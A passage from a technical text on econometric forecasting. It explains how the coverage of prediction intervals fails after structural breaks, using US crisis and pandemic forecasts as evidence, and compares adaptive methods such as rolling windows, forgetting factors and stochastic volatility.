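$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\;\overline{SL}}{\hat\sigma},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is an estimate of the variability of the losses that allows for correlation over time. A value above 1.645 indicates a forecast breakdown at the 5% level. For an expanding window, $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated long-run variance of the squared forecast errors. If the forecaster instead estimates the regression once on $m$ observations, that variance must be multiplied by $1+n/m$, because the same residual average enters every surprise.

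Because least squares fits part of the noise, surprises are positive on average even without a break. Giacomini and Rossi subtract an estimate of this effect. For an expanding window and $k$ coefficients, the correction to the average surprise is

$$\frac{2k\sigma^2}{n}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{n}{m}\right).$$

In the growth regression, $k$ is 6, and the replay began with 107 quarters and produced 100 forecasts. Suppose the squared residuals average 4 and the squared forecast errors average 5.5. If the errors are normal and independent, the squared forecast errors have a standard deviation of about 7.8, so the uncorrected statistic is 10 × 1.5 / 7.8 = 1.9, which indicates a breakdown. Subtracting the correction of 0.32 from the difference in averages reduces the statistic to 1.5, which is no longer significant.

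The right response to a breakdown depends on how the forecasts are used. If only the variance of the shocks has increased, the point forecasts may still be as good as possible, and there is no reason to change the equation. But Giacomini and Rossi point out that for an interval, a breakdown is a sign of unreliability whatever the cause. They found a breakdown in forecasts of US inflation from the Phillips curve, a regression that relates inflation to unemployment. By regressing the surprises on economic variables, they linked it to the volatility of inflation and to changes in monetary policy. Such a regression can also give advance warning of a breakdown if the variables are known at the forecast date.

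An ordinary test for a structural break checks whether coefficients changed, not whether forecasts are reliable, and it can raise false alarms. In one simulation, the coefficients were constant and the predictor was the actual US unemployment rate, whose behaviour changed over time. A standard break test rejected stability in every simulated sample. The breakdown test, which does not compare coefficients across periods, correctly indicated that the forecasts were reliable.

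The test's own weakness is that it averages forecast losses over time. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, explain that with a fixed estimation sample it amounts to testing for a single change in the average loss at the date where the forecasts begin. If forecasting performance deteriorates much later, the good forecasts before the change weaken the evidence. Re-estimating the regression weakens it further, because squared errors from after the break enter the average squared residual with which later errors are compared. Later versions of the test try many starting dates, or compare neighbouring blocks of forecasts to detect short failures. Casini and Perron favour a fixed estimation sample because it gives the most power, but a forecaster who updates the regression would then be testing different intervals from the ones they issued.

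A break before the first forecast inflates the residuals and leaves the intervals too wide, which can make the average surprise negative. The one-sided test does not detect this. Giacomini and Rossi suggest a two-sided version for users who also lose from overstated uncertainty, such as an investor who takes too little risk.

Like the counts, this test has little power in short records if the forecaster insists on a 5% false alarm rate. Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy*, argue that the usual procedures put a lot of weight on avoiding false alarms, although missing a real breakdown may have serious consequences for a central bank. Their method takes those consequences into account when setting the false alarm rate. Similarly, with 40 quarterly intervals, treating four misses as a warning, instead of five, raises the false alarm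 rate from 5% to 14% and the chance of noticing that coverage is really 90% from 37% to 58%.

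## What happened to coverage in recessions and other abrupt shocks

For more than twenty years before the 2008 financial crisis, constant-variance models of the US economy produced intervals that were much too wide. During the crisis, intervals from such models failed to contain the actual outcomes for several quarters in a row. The main studies tested 68%, 70% or 90% intervals, so their results don't apply directly to 95% intervals.

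### US forecasts from 1985 to 2008

Clark (2009), in *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility*, tested 70% intervals for GDP growth, unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the US central bank steers. Most of the models were vector autoregressions, systems of regressions that predict each variable from past values of all the variables. In each quarter from the start of 1985 to the third quarter of 2008, Clark re-estimated the models on the data available at the time and issued new intervals, which gave 95 forecasts one quarter ahead. Clark checked the growth and inflation intervals against the second published estimates, not today's revised figures.

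Clark's main models used a steady-state prior, an assumption that pulls each variable's long-run average towards a preset value, such as 3% for GDP growth. The table compares these models with simple autoregressions and with versions that use stochastic volatility, in which the variance of the shocks changes randomly over time.

| Coverage of nominal 70% intervals, one quarter ahead | GDP growth | Unemployment | Inflation | Funds rate |
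|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, constant variance | 94.7% | 88.4% | 86.3% | 94.7% |
| Steady-state prior, constant variance, expanding window | 88.4% | 86.3% | 84.2% | 94.7% |
| Steady-state prior, constant variance, 20-year rolling window | 85.3% | 84.2% | 73.7% | 90.5% |
| Steady-state prior, stochastic volatility, expanding window | 70.5% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 80.0% |
| Steady-state prior, stochastic volatility, rolling window | 70.5% | 72.6% | 71.6% | 78.9% |

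With 95 independent forecasts, the standard error of coverage is 4.7 percentage points, so every figure in the first two rows is at least three standard errors too high. Coverage was too high because the variance of the shocks fell. US growth and inflation became much steadier in the mid-1980s (the Great Moderation), but the expanding window began in 1961, so the estimated variance averaged over volatile and calm decades.

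If the errors were normal, 88.4% coverage would mean that the intervals for GDP growth were about 1.5 times as wide as they should have been. 95% intervals that were too wide by the same factor would cover 99.7% of outcomes and would probably have no misses in 95 quarters.

The rolling window helped somewhat, because the volatile years eventually dropped out of it. The rolling and expanding windows gave fairly similar intervals until roughly the late 1990s, and the volatile years did not leave the rolling sample entirely until late 2007.

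Stochastic volatility brought coverage within 3 percentage points of nominal for every variable except the funds rate. It also improved Clark's other measures of calibration, but it did not make the errors independent. With an expanding window, the correlation between successive normalised errors for the funds rate was still about 0.5, so a forecast that was too high was usually followed by another.

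### Correct coverage with the misses on one side

One of Clark's coverage rates is almost exactly right only because too many outcomes below the interval offset too few above it. In forecasts of the funds rate two years ahead, 70% intervals from a vector autoregression without the steady-state prior, estimated on a rolling window, covered 70.5% of outcomes. Of the 88 outcomes, 24 were below the interval and 2 were above it. A calibrated interval would have missed about 13 on each side.

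The long-run interest rate implied by the model was too high, so the forecasts drifted upwards as the horizon lengthened. On average, they were too high by 0.16 percentage points one quarter ahead and by 1.25 points two years ahead. At one quarter, the bias was small, and the interval covered 93% of outcomes because it was too wide. At two years, the interval was probably still too wide, but the bias placed it so high that outcomes often fell below its lower limit, which reduced coverage to 70%.

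Correcting only the width of the intervals can make coverage worse when the forecasts are biased. The stochastic-volatility model with an expanding window also forecast the funds rate too high two years ahead, by 0.87 points on average, and its 70% intervals covered 57% of outcomes. The shortfall could be chance, because the 88 forecasts are for overlapping two-year periods and contain much less information than 88 independent ones would. But narrower intervals around biased forecasts would be expected to cover too few outcomes.

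### The financial crisis of 2008–09

Clark's evaluation ends just before the worst quarter of the recession. Volatility was already rising by then, and Clark warned that a model with constant variances fitted to 1985–2008 would probably give intervals for 2009 that were too narrow. The assumption of constant variances had made earlier intervals too wide, because it bases their width on the average volatility of the sample. The sample available in 1985 was more volatile than the years that followed, but the 1985–2008 sample consisted almost entirely of calm years.

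Diebold, Schorfheide and Shin (2016), in *Real-Time Forecast Evaluation of DSGE Models with Stochastic Volatility*, followed US forecasts through the crisis. A DSGE, or dynamic stochastic general equilibrium, model derives its equations from assumptions about how households, firms and the central bank behave. It is more restrictive than an ordinary regression, but the constant-variance version sets its interval widths in a similar way. Diebold and colleagues re-estimated their models every quarter on an expanding window that began in 1964, and made 78 one-quarter-ahead forecasts for late 1991 to early 2011.

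They also reported results for the 65 forecasts up to the end of 2007. The two sets of coverage rates and test statistics are enough to work out how many outcomes fell inside the intervals in the remaining 13 quarters. The middle columns are for a model that allowed the variances to change once, at the end of 1984, so its later intervals were based on the calm period.

| Hits of nominal 70% intervals | Constant variance, to 2007 | Constant variance, 2008–11 | Variance break in 1984, to 2007 | Variance break in 1984, 2008–11 | Stochastic volatility, to 2007 | Stochastic volatility, 2008–11 |
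|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 60 of 65 | 9 of 13 | 51 of 65 | 8 of 13 | 51 of 65 | 8 of 13 |
| Inflation | 59 of 65 | 9 of 13 | 51 of 65 | 7 of 13 | 50 of 65 | 9 of 13 |
| Funds rate | 59 of 65 | 8 of 13 | 45 of 65 | 3 of 13 | 49 of 65 | 8 of 13 |

From 2008 on, the constant-variance model's 70% intervals for GDP growth contained nine of 13 outcomes, about as many as calibrated intervals would. Up to 2007, they had contained 92%. The model's forecast errors had become much larger. Its root mean squared error was 0.49 percentage points of quarterly (not annualised) growth up to 2007, and the figures for the two samples imply about 1.2 points from 2008 on. Coverage did not fall below 70% by more than rounding because the intervals had been far too wide before the crisis.

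The timing of the misses is less reassuring. The independence statistics imply that the 70% intervals' four crisis misses for GDP growth came in consecutive quarters, while none of the five earlier misses was next to another. The same model's 90% intervals missed only three times in 78 quarters, and these misses were also consecutive. They must belong to the same run, since any outcome outside the 90% interval is also outside the narrower 70% interval. So the 90% intervals covered all 65 outcomes up to 2007 and 10 of the 13 afterwards, or 77%.

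Coverage of the 90% intervals averaged 96% over the full period, so they would seem wider than necessary if judged by that average alone.

These counts also show why 70% coverage is a poor guide to 95% coverage in a crisis. With normal errors, a third of the outcomes outside a 70% interval are also outside a 90% interval, but here three of the four were. A few errors were very large and the rest were fairly ordinary, so coverage held up at 70% but not at 90%. A 95% interval would have been about a fifth wider than the 90% interval, but Diebold and colleagues did not report whether that would have been enough.

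The model with a variance break in 1984 is the closest available test of Clark's warning. Its 70% intervals for GDP growth were on average 40% narrower than the constant-variance ones. They still covered eight of the 13 growth outcomes, but only three for the funds rate. The funds rate was close to zero for much of this period, and the outcomes clustered near the bottom of the forecast distributions, so the forecasts were also persistently too high. The change that improved the intervals before the crisis therefore made them worse during it. Diebold and colleagues note that in the last quarter of 2008, when output fell sharply and unexpectedly, the constant-variance model gave the outcome a higher probability than its competitors did, because its variance estimate still reflected the volatile years before 1984.

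Coverage for the funds rate was also much worse at longer horizons. Over the full period, the constant-variance model's nominal 90% intervals covered 96% of outcomes one quarter ahead, 79% one year ahead and 66% two years ahead.

Clark and Ravazzolo (2012), in *The Macroeconomic Forecasting Performance of Autoregressive Models with Alternative Specifications*, found the same sequence with ordinary autoregressions and vector autoregressions, which are closer to the growth regression. They compared the log scores of US forecasts in 2006–10. A log score is the logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to the outcome. Before the crisis, the vector autoregression with stochastic volatility generally scored better than the one with constant variances, because it had adjusted to the Great Moderation. When the crisis began, its narrower distributions gave even less probability to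 the extreme outcomes, and the constant-variance model scored better for a few quarters. Once its estimated volatility had risen enough, the stochastic-volatility model scored better again.

A few quarters can dominate an average log score. Up to 2007, an autoregression with stochastic volatility scored 0.27 better than one with constant variances at forecasting UK growth eight quarters ahead. When Clark and Ravazzolo included the crisis and its aftermath, it scored 2.87 worse, meaning that the typical density it gave to an outcome was about one-eighteenth of the constant-variance model's. At one quarter ahead, it still scored 0.24 better. The long-horizon forecasts had extended the low volatility of the mid-2000s into the crisis, and re-estimating the model could not correct them because they had been issued up to two years earlier.

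### The Federal Reserve's error bands

Central banks often base the width of their intervals on past forecast errors rather than on a regression. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, uses errors from the previous 20 years. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) describes the method. For each variable and horizon, the Committee averages the root mean squared errors of several forecasters, including its own members, the Federal Reserve's staff, other government bodies and two private surveys. If the errors are normally distributed, the forecast plus or minus this average should contain about 68% of outcomes, which the Committee rounds to 70%.

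The crisis made the bands much wider. Root mean squared errors were substantially larger in 1996–2015 than in 1988–2007, especially for growth and unemployment. In the later period, first-quarter forecasts of the following year's growth had a root mean squared error of 2.1 percentage points. When the Committee began to publish error estimates in late 2007, it based them on roughly the earlier, calmer period, so the bands were narrowest just before some of the largest errors in decades.

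Reifschneider and Tulip point out that using the 1996–2015 figures means implicitly assuming one such crisis every twenty years. If crises are rarer than that, the bands are too wide. The next change in the bands will also come at an arbitrary date, because the errors for 2009 will drop out when the window moves to 2010–2029, whether or not another financial crisis has become less likely.

When Reifschneider and Tulip checked the bands against the errors of 1996–2015, coverage was 63% to 78% for growth, depending on the horizon, and 73% to 85% for unemployment. Very few of the differences from 68% were statistically significant. But the same errors had determined the width of the bands, so if all the errors had been twice as large, the bands would have been twice as wide and coverage would not have changed.

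An invented example shows how little such a test can reveal. Of 20 yearly errors, 18 come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the other two, from crisis years, are −5 points. The root mean squared error is 2.1 points. A band of ±2.1 points contains about 84% of the ordinary errors and neither crisis error, so overall coverage is 76%. That is close to the benchmark, although the band is too wide in normal years and fails in both crisis years.

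The test also has little power, as Reifschneider and Tulip acknowledge. Twenty years of forecasts contain few independent errors, particularly when forecasts span several years and different forecasters' errors are highly correlated (typically 0.85 to 0.98). For unemployment forecasts five quarters ahead, even 85% coverage gave a p-value of 0.10.

Interest rate forecasts had the same fault as Clark's. At horizons of 12 and 13 quarters, the bands for the three-month Treasury bill rate contained 55% of outcomes, and the other 45% all fell below them. Forecasters had overpredicted interest rates since the mid-1980s, partly because the long-run level of rates was falling. Widening the bands equally on both sides to catch those outcomes would have raised their upper limits needlessly.

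The Committee's own projections from late 2007 to 2015 seem to have done better. The bands contained 72% of outcomes for growth, 78% for unemployment and 75% for inflation. But these bands are based on errors from 1996–2015, including those from the crisis, so the percentages don't measure how the narrower bands available in 2007 would have performed.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) used about 150 years of annual data for up to 18 countries to forecast the average of a variable over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. Its nominal 68% intervals came from simple models with constant parameters. The evaluation began just after the First World War, so it includes both the Great Depression and the Second World War. For variables without a persistent drift, such as growth in GDP per person, half of the coverage rates from a first-order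 autoregression were between 61% and 80% at the ten-year horizon. Chance alone would produce a spread of roughly that size, because a century contains only about ten separate decades. At 25 years, the middle half of the coverage rates ran from 53% to 78%, and at 50 years no model appeared well calibrated.

Those results are encouraging for someone forecasting average growth over a decade. They are little evidence of how well quarterly intervals keep their coverage, because a decade's average smooths over a crash and the recovery that follows it.

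### The first miss and the later ones

Updating cannot prevent the first miss after an unforeseen shock, but it may prevent later ones. The intervals from Diebold and colleagues' constant-variance model missed GDP growth four times in a row, and a faster response might have prevented up to three of those misses.

An expanding window that already contained about 178 quarters was bound to respond slowly. But even models that respond much faster needed some time, and in Clark and Ravazzolo they scored poorly for a few quarters. An interval that widens after the first large error may still be too narrow for the second, so some of the later misses are unavoidable in practice.

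Forecasters can also move the centre of the interval, and surveys show how quickly professionals did so. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018), an International Monetary Fund study, examined growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It found 153 recessions, defined as calendar years in which output fell. The table shows how the average private-sector forecast for those years changed.

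| Date of forecast | Recessions missed, out of 153 | Mean error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | −5.85 |
| October of the year before | 139 | −4.82 |
| April of the recession year | 69 | −2.01 |
| October of the recession year | 35 | −0.41 |

A recession counts as missed if the average forecast was still for positive growth. The IMF's forecasts were almost identical, and leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis made little difference. In April of the year before, forecasters wrongly predicted a recession in only 8 of 1,153 cases where none occurred.

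The errors in the first row are large partly because the years were selected after the event for being bad, which makes even perfect forecasts look poor. If expected growth is 3% and the standard deviation is 2.1 points, about the size of the Federal Reserve's band for the following year, perfect forecasts have a mean error of −3.9 points in the years when output falls. The actual mean error for the advanced economies in the study was −4.7 points, only about 0.8 points worse.

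The table shows more clearly how quickly forecasters learned. Between October and the following April, the mean error fell by more than half. Before that, forecasters had been revising in the right direction, but by too little. They were also too slow to revise for boom years, with December forecasts still about 1.5 points below actual growth.

The survey forecasters could use judgement and monthly news as well as quarterly GDP. A regression's forecasts will respond to a recession later, once the statistical office publishes the growth figure, unless its predictors fall first. Re-estimating the coefficients adds little early in a recession, so most of the improvement then has to come from new values of the predictors, such as a fall in housing permits or in last quarter's growth.

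### The pandemic of 2020

When a shock reverses quickly, updating the regression can cause a second outcome to fall outside the prediction interval. US GDP fell at an annualised rate of about 30% in the second quarter of 2020 and rose at more than 30% in the third.

The growth regression has 207 observations, a residual standard deviation of 2 points and a coefficient of 0.3 on last quarter's growth. If it had forecast 3% for the second quarter, the error would have been −33 points, more than 16 standard deviations, and no plausible 95% interval would have contained the outcome. Re-estimating the regression with that quarter included raises the residual standard deviation from 2 points to 3. Growth in that quarter was also 33 points below its average, which lowers the next forecast by about 10 points, to −7%.

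The unusual predictor value also widens the next interval to roughly 9 points either side of the forecast, so it runs from −16% to 2%. The rebound of more than 30% is far above that range. The interval misses the third quarter partly because the regression extrapolates from the collapse as if it were the start of an ordinary recession.

After that, the intervals become too wide. Even without the rebound, a residual standard deviation of 3 would give an ordinary 95% interval of about 6 points either side of the forecast. If quarterly shocks returned to their old size, this interval would cover 99.7% of outcomes.

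In *Realtime Forecasting with a Standard Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song made real-time forecasts with a vector autoregression they had developed before the pandemic. The model combined 11 monthly and quarterly series. They deliberately left its equations unchanged but excluded the crisis observations when estimating the coefficients. The forecasts were poor in the second quarter of 2020, but afterwards they were about as accurate as the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

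Excluding a few extreme months kept those months from distorting the coefficients and the estimated variance. It could not help at the onset. Schorfheide and Song compared point forecasts, so their result does not establish how often the intervals would have contained the outcomes. (Models built specifically for the pandemic belong to the next section.)

### A university admissions reform

Researchers can measure the coverage of the first intervals after a break when the shock affects thousands of series at once, but not with a single macroeconomic series.

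In 2025, Vietnam abolished separate early-admission rounds for its universities, brought all applicants into one national round and capped the bonus points that some applicants receive. *Do Machine Learning Ensembles Beat Published Quotas?* (Mai and Kang, 2026) had used each degree programme's published quota, past intake and other public information to forecast how many students it would enrol. Its nominal 90% intervals came from conformal prediction, which sets the width from the sizes of past forecast errors rather than from coefficient covariances.

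The intervals covered 89.3% of outcomes in 2024 and 74.6% in 2025, so misses became more than twice as common. The link between quotas and enrolment had changed abruptly: the share of continuing programmes that exactly filled their quota fell from 63% in 2024 to about 10% in 2025. Point forecasts also got worse. In 2024, one of the best models had an average absolute error of 11.3 students per programme, compared with 12.4 when the quota itself was used as the forecast. In 2025, the model was no more accurate than the quota.

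The fall in coverage may overstate the effect of the reform. For 2024, Mai and Kang estimated each model on some universities and tested it on others in the same year. For 2025, they had to forecast a new year, which is usually harder even without a reform. The test contained 3,348 programmes, far too many for ordinary sampling error to explain a 15-point drop. But all the programmes experienced the same reform, so the result is only one example of a policy shock.

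For 2026, Mai and Kang projected a total intake of about 628,000 students at 257 reporting campuses and compared it with a range of 605,000 to 662,000 based on the years before and after the reform.

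## Making the regression adapt to change

A forecaster can make a regression adapt faster to a break by giving less weight to old data, correcting for the latest forecast errors, letting the parameters drift or adding the break to the equation. Like any updating, these methods mainly help from the second forecast after a break onwards. Most of them also make the intervals wider or less steady when nothing has changed.

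### Rolling windows and forgetting factors

The simplest repair is a rolling window, which re-estimates the regression on a fixed number of the latest observations. In the earlier example of a regression with only an intercept, suppose the mean rises by three standard deviations. After ten new observations, a quarter of a 40-observation window comes from after the break, and the bias has fallen from 3 to 2.25 standard deviations. The residual variance is 1 + 9 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 2.69, which gives a half-width of 3.21. The upper limit is therefore 0.96 standard deviations above the new mean, and coverage is 83%. With an expanding window that includes 100 old observations, coverage at the same point would be only 44%.

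With a forgetting factor of 0.95, old observations have $0.95^m$ of the total weight after $m$ new ones, or 60% after ten. In the table, the forecaster applies the same weights to the squared residuals, and half-widths are in units of the shocks' standard deviation.

| New observations | Coverage, 40-observation window | Half-width | Coverage, forgetting factor 0.95 | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
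| 0 | 15% | 1.96 | 15% | 1.96 |
| 5 | 55% | 2.76 | 80% | 3.15 |
| 10 | 83% | 3.21 | 95% | 3.49 |
| 20 | 98% | 3.53 | 99% | 3.43 |
| 40 | 95% | 1.96 | 99% | 2.78 |
| 100 | 95% | 1.96 | 96% | 2.01 |

Over the first ten forecasts after the shift, the expected number of misses is 7.2 with the expanding window, 5.0 with the rolling window and 3.4 with the forgetting factor. The forgetting factor responds faster than the rolling window because it gives the newest observation 5% of the weight instead of 2.5%. But it only reduces the weight on old observations and never drops them, so its interval is still 42% too wide after 40 quarters, by which time the rolling window has fully recovered.

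Intervals can have high coverage even when the forecast has a large bias, as with the expanding window. After ten new observations, the forecast with the forgetting factor is still 1.8 standard deviations too low. A regression on those ten observations alone would also have 95% coverage, with a half-width of 2.37 and about a quarter of the forgetting-factor forecast's mean squared error.

If the standard deviation of the shocks doubles instead, coverage after ten observations is 81% with the window and 85% with the forgetting factor, compared with 73% for an expanding window.

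Adapting to change reduces the effective sample, which is a disadvantage in calm periods. In the six-coefficient growth regression, a 40-quarter window makes the typical interval about 9% wider than it would be with 207 quarters. The width also varies more, because the estimated standard deviation of the shocks has a standard error of about 12%. Coverage falls to about 88% when that estimate is two standard errors too low and rises to 99% when it is two standard errors too high. A short window is also more likely to contain only calm years, which was the danger in 2008.

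### How much old data to keep

If the forecaster knows when the break happened, it seems natural to discard everything before it. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that this can be a mistake. With $v_1$ observations from before a mean shift of $\delta$ standard deviations and $v_2$ from after it, the mean squared forecast error of the intercept-only regression, in units of $\sigma^2$, is

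$$1 + \left(\frac{\delta v_1}{v_1+v_2}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{v_1+v_2}.$$

Each old observation adds to the squared bias in the second term and reduces the estimation error in the third. With ten new observations and no old ones, the total is 1.100. Including three old observations lowers it to 1.090 if the shift was half a standard deviation, but including just one raises it to 1.165 if the shift was three standard deviations. Old data are more useful when the break is small or recent, or when the shocks were smaller before it.

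If the coefficients are constant but the error variance has risen, Pesaran and Timmermann recommend estimating the coefficients from all the data and the variance only from the data after the break. This hardly changes the point forecast but has a large effect on coverage. Ten quarters after the errors' standard deviation doubles, using only the ten new errors brings average coverage back from 73% to 95%, although the t multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.23 because ten errors give an imprecise estimate of the variance.

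A forecaster can also keep the old observations but give them less weight. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derived the weights that minimise the mean squared error. For a single mean shift of $\delta$ standard deviations after $T_b$ observations, each new observation should have $1 + T_b\delta^2$ times the weight of each old one. With 100 old observations, ten new ones and a shift of half a standard deviation, the ratio is 26. The old observations together still receive 28% of the total weight, and the mean squared error falls to 1.072. After a shift of three standard deviations, they receive 1%.

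These weights require the date and size of the break. If the date is unknown, the forecaster can average the optimal weights over all possible dates. For a break a fraction $b$ of the way through a long sample of $T$ observations, the weights are close to zero before the break and $1/(T(1-b))$ after it. An observation at fraction $a$ therefore gets weight from every possible break that came before it:

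$$w(a) = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^a \frac{db}{1-b} = -\frac{\ln(1-a)}{T}.$$

With 110 observations, a 20-quarter-old observation has 36% of the latest one's weight, about the same as with a forgetting factor of 0.95. At 50 quarters it still has 17%, compared with 8% under the forgetting factor. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the break because, in a long sample, the size matters much less than its date.

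Pesaran and colleagues tested the weights on simulated series of 100 observations in which the mean shifted just before the last five. The table shows mean squared errors relative to those of a regression that weights all observations equally.

| Method | Shift of 0.5 standard deviations | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weights, date and size known | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Optimal weights, date and size estimated | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
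| Only data after the estimated break | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Averaged weights, any date possible | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Averaged weights, break known to be in the last quarter of the sample | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

After a small shift, the break date is estimated so poorly that ignoring the break works better, but after a large shift the date is easy to find and the estimate is worth using. When Pesaran and colleagues forecast GDP growth from the yield spread in nine industrial economies between 1994 and 2009, methods based on estimated break dates did poorly, and the averaged weights gave the largest improvement over equal weighting.

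Choosing a forgetting factor from the data is risky in short samples. In another of their simulations, the forecaster picked the factor that would have best predicted the last 25 observations. With 50 observations and a small slope change, the mean squared error was 31% higher than with equal weights. With 200 observations, it was 2% higher.

The choice also depends on how often breaks occur. *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2010) examined this by simulation and on real data. One of its methods averages the forecasts from every window that ends with the latest observation. Another, called monitoring, tests for a break each period and gradually switches to the new data once it finds one. The table shows root mean squared errors relative to an expanding window, over 50 forecasts from an autoregression whose intercept shifts after the first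 ten forecasts and whose shocks have a standard deviation of 1.

| Method | No break | Shift of 0.4 | Shift of 0.8 | Shift of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-observation window | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| 60-observation window | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Forgetting factor of 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Average over forgetting factors of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
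| Average over all windows | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Monitoring, with a 20-period transition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

When there is no break, the low forgetting factors raise the error by 25%, while a 20-observation window raises it by 9%. The low factors also do no better than that window after the largest shift. Averaging over all windows adds almost no error in calm periods and still removes about a quarter of the error after the largest shift.

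Results for real series were similar. About a third of the 94 UK series contained breaks. Across the 94, averaging over windows cut the root mean squared error by about 10% in 2000–08, and a forgetting factor of 0.95 cut it by 9%. Only six of the 97 US series contained breaks, and averaging changed the error by anything from a 3% increase to a 5% reduction, depending on the period. Eklund and colleagues consider averaging a useful default.

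These comparisons all rank methods by squared error, which measures how close the forecasts came to the outcomes, not whether the intervals had the right width. Averaging forecasts from different estimation windows leaves the width undefined, because each window has its own residual variance. The forecaster then has to measure the errors of the averaged forecast directly, as the next section describes.

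### Intercept corrections and differencing

A forecaster can use an intercept correction instead of reweighting the data. The correction adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. In the regression with only an intercept, this makes the forecast equal to the last outcome, so the bias disappears one quarter after a shift.

But the last outcome contains its own shock, so the forecast error becomes $\varepsilon_{t+1} - \varepsilon_t$, with variance $2\sigma^2$. A 95% interval then needs a half-width of 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard deviations, 41% more than without the correction, in every quarter. A forecaster who corrects the forecast but keeps the old width will have 83% coverage even if no break ever happens.

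Adding the average of the last four errors raises the error variance to $1.25\sigma^2$ and widens the interval by 12%, less than the full correction does. After a shift of three standard deviations, coverage is 23%, 48%, 73%, 90% and 95% for the first five forecasts. With the full correction, coverage is 44% for the first forecast and 95% for the rest.

Outliers are a problem for both versions. Suppose a strike puts one outcome four standard deviations below the forecast, and the series then returns to normal. The full correction carries the whole error into the next forecast, whose interval then has an 11% chance of containing the outcome. The four-quarter average carries one-fourth of the error into each of the next four forecasts, and coverage is about 86% in those quarters. In 2020, the growth regression's forecast for the third quarter was −7%. Adding the second quarter's error of −33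 points would have lowered it to −40%, but actual growth exceeded 30%.

Differencing, or forecasting the change in growth instead of its level, removes the mean from the equation, so in this simple case it has the same effect as the full correction. Clements and Hendry (1996) showed in *Intercept corrections and structural change* that, when the economy changes, vector autoregressions in differences can forecast better than models that pull the variables back towards an estimated long-run relationship. Intercept corrections can improve the latter models, but may reduce bias only by increasing the variance of the forecast errors.

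### Coefficients and variances that drift

When the coefficients follow a random walk, the assumed size of the random steps determines how fast the forecasts adapt.

In an intercept-only model, a drifting intercept with steps of 0.05 shock standard deviations gives the same point forecasts as a forgetting factor of 0.95, but its coverage after a break is much worse. Ten quarters after the three-standard-deviation shift, coverage is 58% instead of 95%, and it takes about 40 quarters to reach 94%. The difference comes entirely from the width of the intervals. The drifting model treats the shock variance as known, so its half-width stays at 2.01.

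Larger steps speed up the recovery. With steps of half a standard deviation, the first four forecasts after the shift have coverage of 33%, 73%, 89% and 95%. However, the half-width is 2.51, and the interval covers 98% of outcomes while the mean is constant, because the model must allow for a large move every quarter even though a sudden break happens only once. The model also becomes hard to estimate as the equation grows. Eklund and colleagues point out that ten predictors would need ten drifting coefficients, which is demanding for a forecaster who wants to compare several equations.

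Stochastic volatility lets the variance of the shocks drift instead. In the usual version, its logarithm follows a random walk:

$$\log \sigma_t^2 = \log \sigma_{t-1}^2 + e_t .$$

After a large error, the model raises its estimate of the current variance and expects it to stay high, so the next interval widens. The model also gives that quarter less influence on the coefficients. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, illustrate this with a regression of a variable on its own last value. If $\omega^2$ is the variance of the prior belief about the slope, a new observation moves the estimate from the prior towards the slope that would fit this observation alone by the fraction

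$$\frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2 + \sigma_t^2/y_{t-1}^2}.$$

For example, suppose $\omega$ is 0.2 and last quarter's growth was 4 points from its mean. With a shock standard deviation of 2 points, the estimate moves 14% of the way. If the model instead puts that quarter's standard deviation at 20 points, the estimate moves only 0.2% of the way.

Letting the variance change over time can prevent a false diagnosis of a coefficient break. Carriero and colleagues re-estimated a vector autoregression of 16 monthly US series through 2020 and early 2021. Some coefficients changed considerably under a constant variance, but most barely moved when the variance could change.

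Stochastic volatility brought the coverage of Clark's intervals for growth and inflation close to nominal, but it does not correct a biased forecast. If the mean shifts by three standard deviations and the forecast does not change, a symmetric interval must be 2.4 times as wide as before to cover 95% of outcomes.

In calm periods, stochastic volatility harms forecasts more at longer horizons, because a random walk in the log variance makes the distant future look very uncertain. If the monthly steps have a standard deviation of 0.3, the expected variance two years ahead is 2.9 times the current one. Carriero and colleagues compared forecasts from 1975 to 2017 using the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the accuracy of a whole forecast distribution. One month ahead, the model with stochastic volatility was about as good as the constant-variance model or somewhat better. Two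 years ahead, the constant-variance model was often 20% to 25% better.

### Extreme observations in the pandemic

US payroll employment fell by about 15% between March and April 2020, almost 16 times the previous record monthly decline. A forecaster could leave such an observation in the data, drop it or use a model that allows for outliers.

Including the data from April 2020 in a constant-variance model badly distorted its forecasts. With data up to April, Carriero and colleagues' model predicted that payrolls would shrink in May at an annualised rate of 136%, and its 68% interval for a year ahead was at least 100 percentage points wide. With stochastic volatility, the model predicted a decline of only 18% for May. But this version treats every change in volatility as lasting, so it projected April's high volatility far into the future. In the spring of 2020, its intervals were typically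 even wider than those of the constant-variance model.

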